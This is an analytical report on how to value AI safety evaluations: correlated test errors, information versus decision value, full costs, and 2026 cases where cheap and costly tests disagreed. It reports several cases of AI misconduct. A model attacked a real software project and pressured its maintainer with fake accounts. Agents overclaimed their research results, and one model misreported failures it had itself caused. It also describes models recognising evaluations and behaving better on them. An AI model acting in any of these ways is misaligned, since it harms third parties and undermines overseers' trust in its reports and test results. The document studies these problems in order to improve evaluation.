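Suppose n tests all estimate the same quantity, such as how much a model helps a novice attacker. Each estimate has an error variance of σ² (the square of its typical error), and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as the developer adds tests. The first does not, because it comes from mistakes that the tests share. The n tests are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, two tests are worth 1.33 independent tests, ten are worth 1.82, and no number of tests is worth more than two. (The formula is exact only if all the tests have the same error variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes.)

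Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit for reports that all draw on one piece of evidence. The gain from each extra report eventually becomes inversely proportional to the square of the number of reports.

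Overlap between tests can make the ratio misleading. Suppose a cheap test costs $1,000 and has an error variance of 4, and the errors of any two cheap tests have a correlation of 0.5. An expert study costs $40,000 and has an error variance of 1, and its errors are independent of the other tests' errors. The table uses precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance, as the measure of benefit.

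| Tests bought | Cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cheap test | $1,000 | 0.25 |
| 3 cheap tests | $3,000 | 0.38 |
| 40 cheap tests | $40,000 | 0.49 |
| 1 expert study | $40,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 cheap tests and 1 expert study | $43,000 | 1.38 |

One cheap test gives ten times as much precision per dollar as the expert study. But 40 cheap tests, which together cost as much as the study, give less than half its precision because their errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, the 40 tests would give ten times the study's precision.

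A developer can largely avoid this mistake by recalculating the benefits after every purchase. The second cheap test adds 0.083 to the precision, the third adds 0.042 and the fourth adds 0.025. The expert study also adds 0.025 per $1,000, so a developer following the rule would switch to the study after three or four cheap tests. A budget of $44,000 is enough for this. With $40,000, the developer could no longer afford the study after buying those tests, and would have the same problem as the planner with two sensors.

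The formula uses the correlation between the tests' errors, not their scores. Two excellent tests would give similar scores because both would be right. Errors are hard to observe when nobody knows a model's true risk, but researchers can observe them for automated graders, the language models that score answers in many safety benchmarks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise this above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges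 with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Safety grading may produce a different correlation, but a developer should not assume that graders from different companies make different mistakes.

### How much real benchmarks overlap

Capability benchmarks overlap heavily. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which corresponds to an average correlation of nearly 0.9 between benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Mixing weak and strong models tends to raise such correlations, so one benchmark may be a poorer substitute for another when a developer compares a few leading models.

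Safety benchmarks agree with each other much less than capability benchmarks do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", usually ranked the models similarly, but pairs of benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias often had correlations near or below zero. Two studies found similarly weak agreement between benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks across 18 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared four benchmarks on 12 models and found agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings).

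A safety benchmark can also overlap with capability tests that the developer has already run. *Safetywashing* (2024) first drew wide attention to this by showing that many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. Desai and colleagues still find this overlap in some cases. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ questions often cannot be answered from the short passage provided, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. However, the overlap is far from universal. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

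Benchmarks may also agree because they share a scoring method. In tests by Desai and colleagues, pairs of benchmarks that both used a language model as grader tended to rank models more alike than pairs that claimed to measure the same thing. Some of that agreement could come from shared errors, which would make the results look better confirmed than they are.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks of harmful requests and applied each benchmark's scorer to 13 models' answers to every set of prompts. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099). On one set of prompts, the average unsafe rate was 97% with the benchmark's own scorer and about 12% with another's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive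 because it covers so few models. If the result holds more widely, a developer could learn more by rescoring answers it already has than by paying for another set of similar prompts.

Low correlations mean that safety benchmarks do not duplicate one another, but some may still add no useful information. Two benchmarks might disagree because they measure different real risks or because one of them measures mostly noise. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the benchmarks they compared agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud, but poorly on privacy, political campaigning and hate, where the right answer depends more on context.

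A developer would also need many models to measure the overlap for itself. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, two of their benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative. A developer that relied on a handful of its own models could therefore easily drop a useful test as redundant or pay for two tests that give the same information.

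## Measuring the benefit and the cost of a safety evaluation

A benefit-cost ratio also depends on what the developer counts as benefit and cost. The two main measures of benefit, information in bits and decision value, can rank the same tests in opposite orders.

### Bits and decision value

Let p be the probability, in the developer's judgement, that a model is dangerous. The developer's uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy

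H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.469 bits when p is 10%. If a test flags the model, the probability of danger rises to p₊, and if the test clears it, the probability falls to p₋. The information from the test is the average fall in entropy:

information = H(p) − [P(flag) × H(p₊) + P(clear) × H(p₋)]

Claude Shannon developed this measure for communication, and the statistician Dennis Lindley applied it to experiments in 1956. Researchers still commonly use it to design experiments, as in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026).

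Decision value starts from the losses that follow from each possible action:

decision value = lowest expected loss without the test − average of the lowest expected losses after each result

This is zero if no result would change the developer's action, and it can't be negative, because the developer can always ignore the result.

In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) argued that probabilities alone cannot measure how much an uncertainty matters. In Shannon's theory, losing all one's money on the stock market carries the same information as having whale steak for supper if the two are equally likely.

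Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1m, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from $0 to $2m (the dollars are added here, as Howard gives no currency). Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the company's expected profit by about $10,000. Learning the rival bid would raise it by about $281,000, or 27 times as much, because the company could then bid just below its rival or stay out. Yet if both figures are rounded to the nearest $10,000, learning the rival bid provides only about one bit more information than learning the company's cost (7.6 bits versus 6.6).

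Knowing both figures would be worth about $302,000, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Similarly, the two groups in an uplift trial are worth more together than separately.

### One release decision and two tests

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a $100m loss. Assume for simplicity that safeguards cost $5m and prevent the whole loss. Without any test, the developer should add the safeguards, because releasing the model without them has an expected loss of $10m. Safeguards are the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

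The developer can buy Test A, an expensive and accurate study, or Test B, a cheap and weak benchmark.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1m | $1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the test flags the model | 18.5% | 51% |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 51.4% | 11.8% |
| Chance of danger after a clear result | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| Information | 0.240 bits | 0.0026 bits |
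| Decision value | $3.575m | $0 |
| Bits per $1m | 0.24 | 2.6 |

If Test A flags the model, the developer adds safeguards and pays $5m. If Test A clears it, the developer releases the model without them, at an expected loss of about $0.61m. The average loss is

0.185 × $5m + 0.815 × $0.61m = $1.425m

which is $3.575m less than the $5m the developer would otherwise pay. After deducting the price of the test, the developer gains $2.575m.

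The chance of danger is above 5% after either result of Test B, so the developer adds safeguards in both cases and has wasted $1,000. Yet Test B provides about eleven times as many bits per dollar. Its rate is 2.6 bits per $1m, but spending $1m couldn't yield that much information on this question, because the developer has only 0.469 bits of uncertainty to remove.

The decision value of any test in this example follows from two quantities. Clearing a safe model saves $5m, and clearing a dangerous one adds $95m to the loss. In millions of dollars, the decision value is therefore

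4.5 × specificity − 9.5 × (1 − sensitivity)

or zero if that number is negative. A perfect test would be worth $4.5m. Howard used perfect information in this way, as an upper limit on what any real investigation could be worth. No test of this model can justify a price above $4.5m, however many bits it provides.

Economists have long known that a little information can be worthless. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the standard explanation, which is that one action is best over a range of probabilities, and a result that leaves the probability inside that range has no value. But the paper also proves that even a tiny amount of information has some value if it comes in the form best suited to the decision. For example, a test that conclusively cleared 1% of safe models and flagged every other model would supply only 0.0014 bits, about half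 as much as Test B, but it would be worth $45,000 because the developer could act on the rare occasions when it cleared a model.

### Tests that bits and decision value rank differently

Test B ranks first in bits per dollar only because it is so cheap; Test A provides more bits and more decision value. The ranking by bits can also differ from the ranking by decision value when tests cost the same.

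Tests C and D are two more hypothetical tests of the same model. In Test C, experts try to carry out a dangerous task with the model's help. They succeed with half of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones (sensitivity 0.50, specificity 1.00). Test D is a set of easy questions that nearly all dangerous models and half of the safe ones can answer (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.50).

Test C provides 0.186 bits of information and Test D only 0.066, but Test C has no decision value because the developer would add the safeguards it had already planned whatever the result. Even when the experts fail, the chance of danger is 5.3%, just above the threshold for adding safeguards. Test D is worth $1.775m because a model that fails easy questions is very unlikely to be dangerous, so the developer can skip the safeguards and save their cost.

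The ranking of the tests depends on what the developer would do without a test. The next table shows the decision value of all four tests for different initial chances of danger.

| Initial chance of danger | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.315m | $0 | $0.950m | $0 |
| 5% | $4.038m | $0.475m | $2.375m | $2.138m |
| 10% | $3.575m | $0 | $0 | $1.775m |
| 20% | $2.650m | $0 | $0 | $1.050m |

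At 2%, the developer would release the model without safeguards and so needs a test that can give a convincing warning, which Test C can do but Test D can't. At 10% or 20%, the developer is already being cautious and needs a convincing all-clear. Test C provides more bits than Test D at both 2% and 10%, so comparing bits doesn't reveal that Test D has the higher decision value at 10%.

The table also weakens the case against Test B. When the initial chance is exactly 5%, the developer is indifferent between adding safeguards and leaving them out, so even weak evidence can improve its decision, and Test B is worth $475,000. The test has some value whenever the initial chance is between about 4.2% and 6.2%. A developer that cannot tell a 5% risk from a 10% risk therefore cannot be sure that Test B is worthless.

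Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that when two options have the same cost, the one that yields more bits can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the other's decision value. A ranking by bits can therefore be wrong by any factor. The proof uses two separate questions. One has two equally likely answers, but a wrong answer does almost no harm. The other has one likely answer, so there is less to learn, but a mistake does much more harm.

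Tuisov also proves a limit in the other direction. If a test provides I bits and the largest possible loss is L, its decision value is at most

L × √(0.35 × I)

A test that provides very little information therefore can't have a very large decision value. But the formula's upper limit is too loose to help much with this decision. It is about $3m for Test B, whose true decision value is zero, and about $29m for Test A, more than six times what a perfect test would be worth.

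Bits are the right measure for some purposes. Tuisov shows that they equal decision value if the final task is to state a probability that is graded by the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A developer that only had to publish its estimate of a model's risk might reasonably use bits. They are also easier to calculate because they don't require estimating the losses. But a developer deciding whether to add safeguards will eventually have to estimate those losses.

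The example assumes that the developer cares only about average losses. A company that a single $100m loss could bankrupt might pay more than the average loss to avoid it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the most a company would pay for information with the resulting gain in its expected utility, which can account for risk aversion. In one example, two departments share the same attitude to risk but face different decisions. Over a range of risk attitudes, information raises expected utility more in one department, but the company would pay more for it in the other. The two measures are guaranteed to agree across departments only if the company is risk-neutral. If a developer's biology and cybersecurity teams compete for one testing budget, they should therefore report the most it would be worth paying for each test.

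### What a thousand cheap tests could do

A defender of the ratio could object that an evaluator can run more than one test like Test B. A thousand of them would cost $1m, the same as Test A. If their errors were independent, meaning that an error in one test did not make an error in another more likely, the tests together would nearly settle the question.

| Number of B-type tests | Cost | Decision value if errors are independent |
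|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | up to $3,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $38,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $0.25m |
| 100 | $100,000 | $2.5m |
| 210 | $210,000 | $3.6m |
| 1,000 | $1m | $4.49m |

Running three or fewer tests has no value, because even three clear results leave the chance of danger above 5%. Four clear results lower it to about 4.4%, which is enough to change the decision. About 210 tests are worth as much as Test A at a fifth of its price, and a thousand are worth within about $10,000 of the value of perfect information.

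Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, explain this pattern. Small samples can be worthless until their combined evidence can cross the threshold for action. In large samples, the gap between the value of the tests and the value of perfect information shrinks by a nearly constant factor with each further test. For Test B that factor is about 0.995, and for a series of tests like A it would be about 0.52. In a long series, each A-type result would therefore do the work of about 130 B-type results, which together cost only $130,000. (Matching a single Test A takes more because one result is not a long series.)

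Moscarini and Smith also prove that, with large enough samples, the factor ranks almost any two tests in the same order for every decision-maker, whatever the initial probability and the losses. A developer that can buy independent tests in bulk can therefore decide which kind to buy without estimating the losses, and the ratio correctly favours Test B.

Ranking single tests by decision value per dollar would fail here. Test B has a decision value of zero on its own, so the developer would never buy the first one and would miss a set worth more than $4m. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) describes the underlying result, due to Radner and Stiglitz, that if the first small amount of useful information is worth nothing, larger amounts must bring increasing returns at some point. The developer therefore has to value whole sets of tests, whichever measure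 it uses.

The objection holds only if the tests' errors are independent, and the accuracy of a single test doesn't show whether they are. Suppose B-type tests flag half of all dangerous models 70% of the time. The other half recognise the tests and behave well, so the tests flag them only 50% of the time, the same as safe models. The average sensitivity is still 0.60, so a developer studying one test at a time would not notice that the errors are correlated.

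A thousand tests would catch nearly all the dangerous models of the first kind. They could not distinguish the second kind from safe models, so a model that looked safe would still have a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. The developer would add safeguards regardless of the results, so the $1m of testing would have no decision value. If only one dangerous model in ten were of the second kind, the thousand tests would be worth about $3.5m, roughly the same as Test A.

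Such a shared error is plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as evaluations and to behave differently on them than in similar real situations. A thousand rewordings of one question would also share any fault in that question. The choice between A and B therefore depends more on how much correlated tests can add than on the accuracy of either test alone. The ratio is right about Test B if the errors are independent, but not if many of them are shared.

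### Estimating benefit without knowing the true risk

Every calculation so far assumed that the tests' sensitivity and specificity were known. A developer, unlike a hospital with records of past patients, can rarely check its estimates of them against the true outcome.

Even a large archive of past models would not help much if few were known to be dangerous. To be 95% confident that a test's sensitivity is at least 0.90, a developer would need it to flag 29 out of 29 known dangerous models. If 10% of models are dangerous, finding 29 would take about 290 models, each with its true risk established by some means other than the test.

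The developer loses some of the evidence through its decisions. If it adds safeguards to every model that a test flags, it doesn't find out which of them would have caused harm without safeguards. If it releases a cleared model and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe, or nobody capable of misusing it may have tried.

More testing cannot fully replace the missing outcomes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A model recorded as safe may therefore have dangerous behaviour that nobody has found. In that case, the developer may record a false alarm when a new test correctly flags the model, and will credit an older test that missed the danger with a correct result.

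Researchers can reduce this bias by removing a model's refusals, giving it tools or slightly modifying its weights before testing it. These changes make hidden capabilities easier to find.

Evaluators cannot measure informativeness directly, so they judge it from a test's design. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria: the test should resemble real conditions, register meaningful changes in performance, relate closely to the risk in question and follow good measurement practice. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero or near 100% does badly on the second criterion. Mougan and colleagues want a set of measures that allows for uncertainty, with expert judgement where evidence is lacking, whereas a benefit-cost ratio requires a single number.

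A test's scores can also mislead people about its quality. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark of cyberattack skill may underrate an agent if a limit on how much text it can process stops it too early. A score based only on whether the agent finished the task may miss dangerous steps it took. Either problem can make a test less informative about risk than its evaluators believe, even if its scores are very repeatable.

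The resulting mistakes can be expensive. Suppose the developer believes that Test A has a sensitivity of 0.95, but it is actually 0.80. The test's decision value is then $2.15m, not the $3.575m the developer calculated. At a sensitivity of about 0.68, the test is worth only the $1m it costs, and at 0.57 it is worth nothing. Each percentage point of sensitivity is worth $95,000, compared with $45,000 for a point of specificity, yet sensitivity is usually harder to estimate because it must be measured on dangerous models, which are rarer. Different tests of the same danger sometimes disagree, which at least alerts the developer that one of its estimates may be wrong.

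### Counting the full cost

Cost looks easier to measure than benefit, but developers can easily count too little of it. Suppose a benchmark costs $500,000 to build, the developer uses it 50 times, and each run costs $200. The full cost per use is

$500,000 / 50 + $200 = $10,200

which is 51 times the running cost. A ratio that counts only the running cost will make the benchmark look 51 times better value than it was. If it becomes obsolete after five uses, the full cost is $100,200 per use, or 501 times the running cost. This can happen through saturation, when models score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart.

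Which costs to count depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to build a new benchmark or commission a human study should include the cost of building the benchmark. Once the benchmark exists, that money is already spent, so only the cost of another run matters. The developer should then also count only the information that run adds, which may be very little if the new model is nearly identical to the last one.

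Treating repeat runs as free distorts the ratio most. At $1,000 per use, Test B provides 2.6 bits per $1m. At $10 it would provide 262 bits per $1m, and the ratio approaches infinity as the cost approaches zero. Whatever it costs, the test provides only 0.0026 bits and doesn't change the decision. If it cost $10,200 per use, like the benchmark above, it would provide 0.26 bits per $1m, almost the same as Test A.

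A developer should account for human studies in the same way. Part of Test A's $1m might pay for designing tasks and a grading guide that later studies can reuse. Charging all of that design cost to the first study, while ignoring the cost of building benchmarks, would bias the comparison towards benchmarks.

Published running costs suggest that many automated tests are cheap to repeat, though the best figures are for benchmarks of AI agents' general ability, mostly in software engineering, rather than for safety tests. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that running GPT 5.2 Codex on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, cost $225. Running a varied selection of 100 tasks cost $47 and estimated the full success rate to within 0.8 percentage points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar selection reduced the cost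 for DeepSeek V3.2 from $114 to $20, with an error of the same size.

The best selection of tasks depends on what the developer wants to learn. GPT 5.2 Codex failed 27.4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and 53.0% when another language model selected tasks that looked difficult. Selecting difficult-looking tasks is better for finding failures to study, but it would give a misleading estimate of how often the model fails overall.

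Even the cost of computing can be uncertain. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the cost of test runs on a public leaderboard from records of the text the models processed. On 48 software tasks, the most accurate agent cost $170.78 to run. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but there were too few tasks to establish that the more expensive agent was better.

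For a different run, the leaderboard gave a cost of $489.29, whereas Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76. The published figure was 11.7 times as high because of how the leaderboard counted text that the model had already processed and stored. An error of that size could reverse the ranking of Tests A and B, because Test B loses its lead in bits per dollar once its true cost exceeds about $10,900.

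The recalculated costs cover only payments for using the models, and leave out hosting, external tools and the time of people who review the results. For a safety evaluation, staff time could easily be the largest item. If two researchers each spend five days reading transcripts from a $200 run, and each researcher's time costs $1,000 a day, the evaluation costs $10,200, excluding the cost of building it.

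Delay can cost more than the test itself. Suppose Test A takes 20 working days, during which the developer can't release the model, and each day's delay costs $100,000. The delay then costs $2m and reduces the net gain from the test from $2.575m to $0.575m. At $130,000 a day, the test would no longer be worth running.

A ratio handles delay badly because the delay caused by one test depends on the others. If two 20-day studies run at the same time, they delay the release by 20 days, not 40. Once the developer has decided to run one of them, the other may cause no further delay. A short benchmark also adds no delay if it runs during a long study, but it could if it has to wait for the study's results. The developer therefore needs to estimate the delay from the whole testing schedule instead of adding up a fixed delay for each test.

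Intrusiveness is the hardest cost to express in money, since it includes harms such as a greater risk that someone steals the model's weights. Mougan and colleagues also argue that a regulator should consider an evaluation's burden relative to the company's size and capacity, and how far the company created its own constraints. A $1m study is a much heavier burden for a small developer than for a large one. But if a developer leaves only three days between finishing a model and launching it, it is partly responsible for the delay caused by a two-week evaluation.

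## Where cheap and costly evaluations gave different answers

Developers can rarely check a cheap test against a model's true risk, but they can compare its results with those of a costlier test of the same model. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2026. They are more likely to write up a costly test that contradicts a benchmark than one that confirms it, so these cases show how the results can differ but are a poor guide to how often they do.

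### Biology benchmarks and a laboratory trial

By mid-2025, the leading language models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. If those scores measured how much a model could help a novice, novices with a model should do much better in a real laboratory than novices without one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, using models they picked for their high scores on such benchmarks.

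The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access only, and the other 77 internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

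Nine successes are too few to establish much, even though the result appears to contradict the benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the participants' chances of success or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's observed success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

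Suppose a developer thought, before the trial, that the models were equally likely to double those odds or to make no difference. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if they made no difference, so it should lower the developer's probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. On average, a trial with this much power provides about 0.12 bits of information on that question. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed roughly 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many as they had.

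Other measurements from the same trial tend to favour the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks after the first into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. These steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. After seeing the results, the team also designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimates that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Recording the intermediate steps must have cost little once 153 people were in the laboratory, and the researchers probably learned more about the models' effect from it than from the main measure.

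The benchmark and trial results differ partly because the two kinds of test measure different things. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, so a high score shows what a model can do for someone who knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave novices incorrect DNA sequences and the wrong reagents, and the novices had little basis for noticing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of what they lacked was manual technique. A developer worried about misuse by trained biologists might still learn more from the benchmarks.

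Participants in the trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in all. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $450,000, before the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff. The results appeared 180 days after the last session, more than twice as long as either gap between Anthropic's recent Fable releases. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the sessions ended.

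Whether the trial should have changed a decision depends on how much help to novices the developer would tolerate. The pooled estimate makes it unlikely that models made novices at least three times as likely to succeed, so a developer that would add safeguards only for an effect that large could reasonably have held off, but not one that would add them if models doubled novices' chance of success. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill at using them are both improving.

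### Two models that tied on an index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the output by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, acknowledge that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks. (The first author is Kelly Hong, not the Shen Zhou Hong who led the laboratory trial.)

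The index and the hand grading gave similar results in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. On the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A developer that had looked only at the index would also have concluded that the two models were about equally strong.

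A month later, the index and hand grading gave different results for the next versions. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Kelly Hong (2026) found a 17-point gap under hand grading in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%.

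A gap of 17 points is large, but Epoch has few tasks. The October round used 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round used about as many, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. There would then probably be a real gap, but its true size could easily be 5 or 30 points.

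The hand grading would have changed some decisions but not others. Someone choosing between the two models for research work would have had no reason to prefer either one based on the index, but should prefer Fable 5.2 after the hand grading. A developer that planned extra safeguards for any model able to replace its researchers would treat both the same, because neither met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that Epoch would reject or send back work that met only 65% of the criteria.

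Another cheap index matches the costly test more closely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2. Two indexes built from automated benchmarks can therefore differ in how well they match the same costly test, and a developer can't tell in advance from their prices which will match it better.

### What a model says about harm and what it does

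The cheapest way to find out whether a model would do something harmful is to ask it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute reports that no harm resulted.

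The Institute later replayed the scenario and describes the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When the testers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. But during the replay, it attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise.

The answers showed that the model could identify the harm, but they did not predict how it would behave. A developer that relied on them might have let the model work unsupervised on the open internet, and the replays are a strong reason not to. The replays are weaker evidence about the product customers use, because the Institute had switched off safeguards that might have blocked the attack. The original exercise also exposed somebody else's software project to a real attack, a harm that would not appear in a testing budget.

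Epoch found a similar gap between what models claim and what they achieve in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tests whether AI agents can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. According to the subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". Reading the agents' reports would have cost far less than checking their techniques, but would have led a developer to overestimate the agents' ability.

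### A cheap setting of the same test

A developer can also save money by running a good test with a smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured the effect on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges in which an AI agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model attempted every challenge three times. The researchers then rescored the finished attempts, counting a success only if it had cost $0.80 or less. The full runs had higher limits, usually $2.10 per attempt.

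| Model | Solved for $0.80 or less | Solved in the full run | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

The cap hid a quarter of what Claude Opus 4.8 could do, but it would hardly have affected a developer's view of GPT-5.5. It did not change the order of the three models, so a developer that only wanted to rank them could have used the cheap setting. But if a developer added safeguards to any model that solved more than 60% of the challenges, using the cheap setting would have left Opus 4.8 without them.

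The cap saved only $18.45 on testing DeepSeek v4 Flash, reducing the cost from $48.88 to $30.43. Even the full runs may understate what the models can do, because success rates were still rising as spending approached the limit. A determined attacker could also spend far more than $2.10 on one target.

GPT-6 Astra made much the same mistake in Epoch's October tests. In a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

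Refusals distorted the Cybench results even more. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%, at a total cost of $1.64. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and scored 9.4%, for $1.55. Because Sol stopped so quickly, its cost per solved challenge was only $0.42, the lowest of any model. A ranking by successes per dollar would put that run first, although it was among the least informative about what the model could do.

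After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol scored 87.2% on the same challenges. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole change to verification, because OpenAI's service may have changed in other ways between the runs. A score that includes many refusals still helps a developer check whether its safeguards hold, but it does not measure what an attacker could do after getting around them.

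Running each prompt only a few times is another way to save money. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares three runs of each of 90 prompts with 100 runs of each. With three runs, the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3N-E4B had almost the same safety score, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 runs, they failed 7.8% and 19.5% of the time. The paper estimates that testing 225 prompts would cost $0.06 per model with three runs each and $0.95 with 50.

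However, the number of runs cannot explain the whole gap. The paper's scoring gives full marks for a safe answer and half marks for one that fails to refuse clearly. The average scores on the longer test would then be about 0.92 and 0.88. Three runs of 90 prompts make 270 answers, which should be enough to detect a failure rate of 8% or 20%, so something else about the scoring or the runs must have differed.

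The failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were answers that did not explicitly refuse. If only harmful answers count, the failure rate is 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4% for Gemma.

The longer test is better at finding the prompts on which a model occasionally fails. For all four models in the study, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after many runs than after three. A developer can get an average failure rate by running many different prompts once each, but it has to repeat a particular dangerous request to find out whether that request ever succeeds.

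### Why a benchmark stops informing

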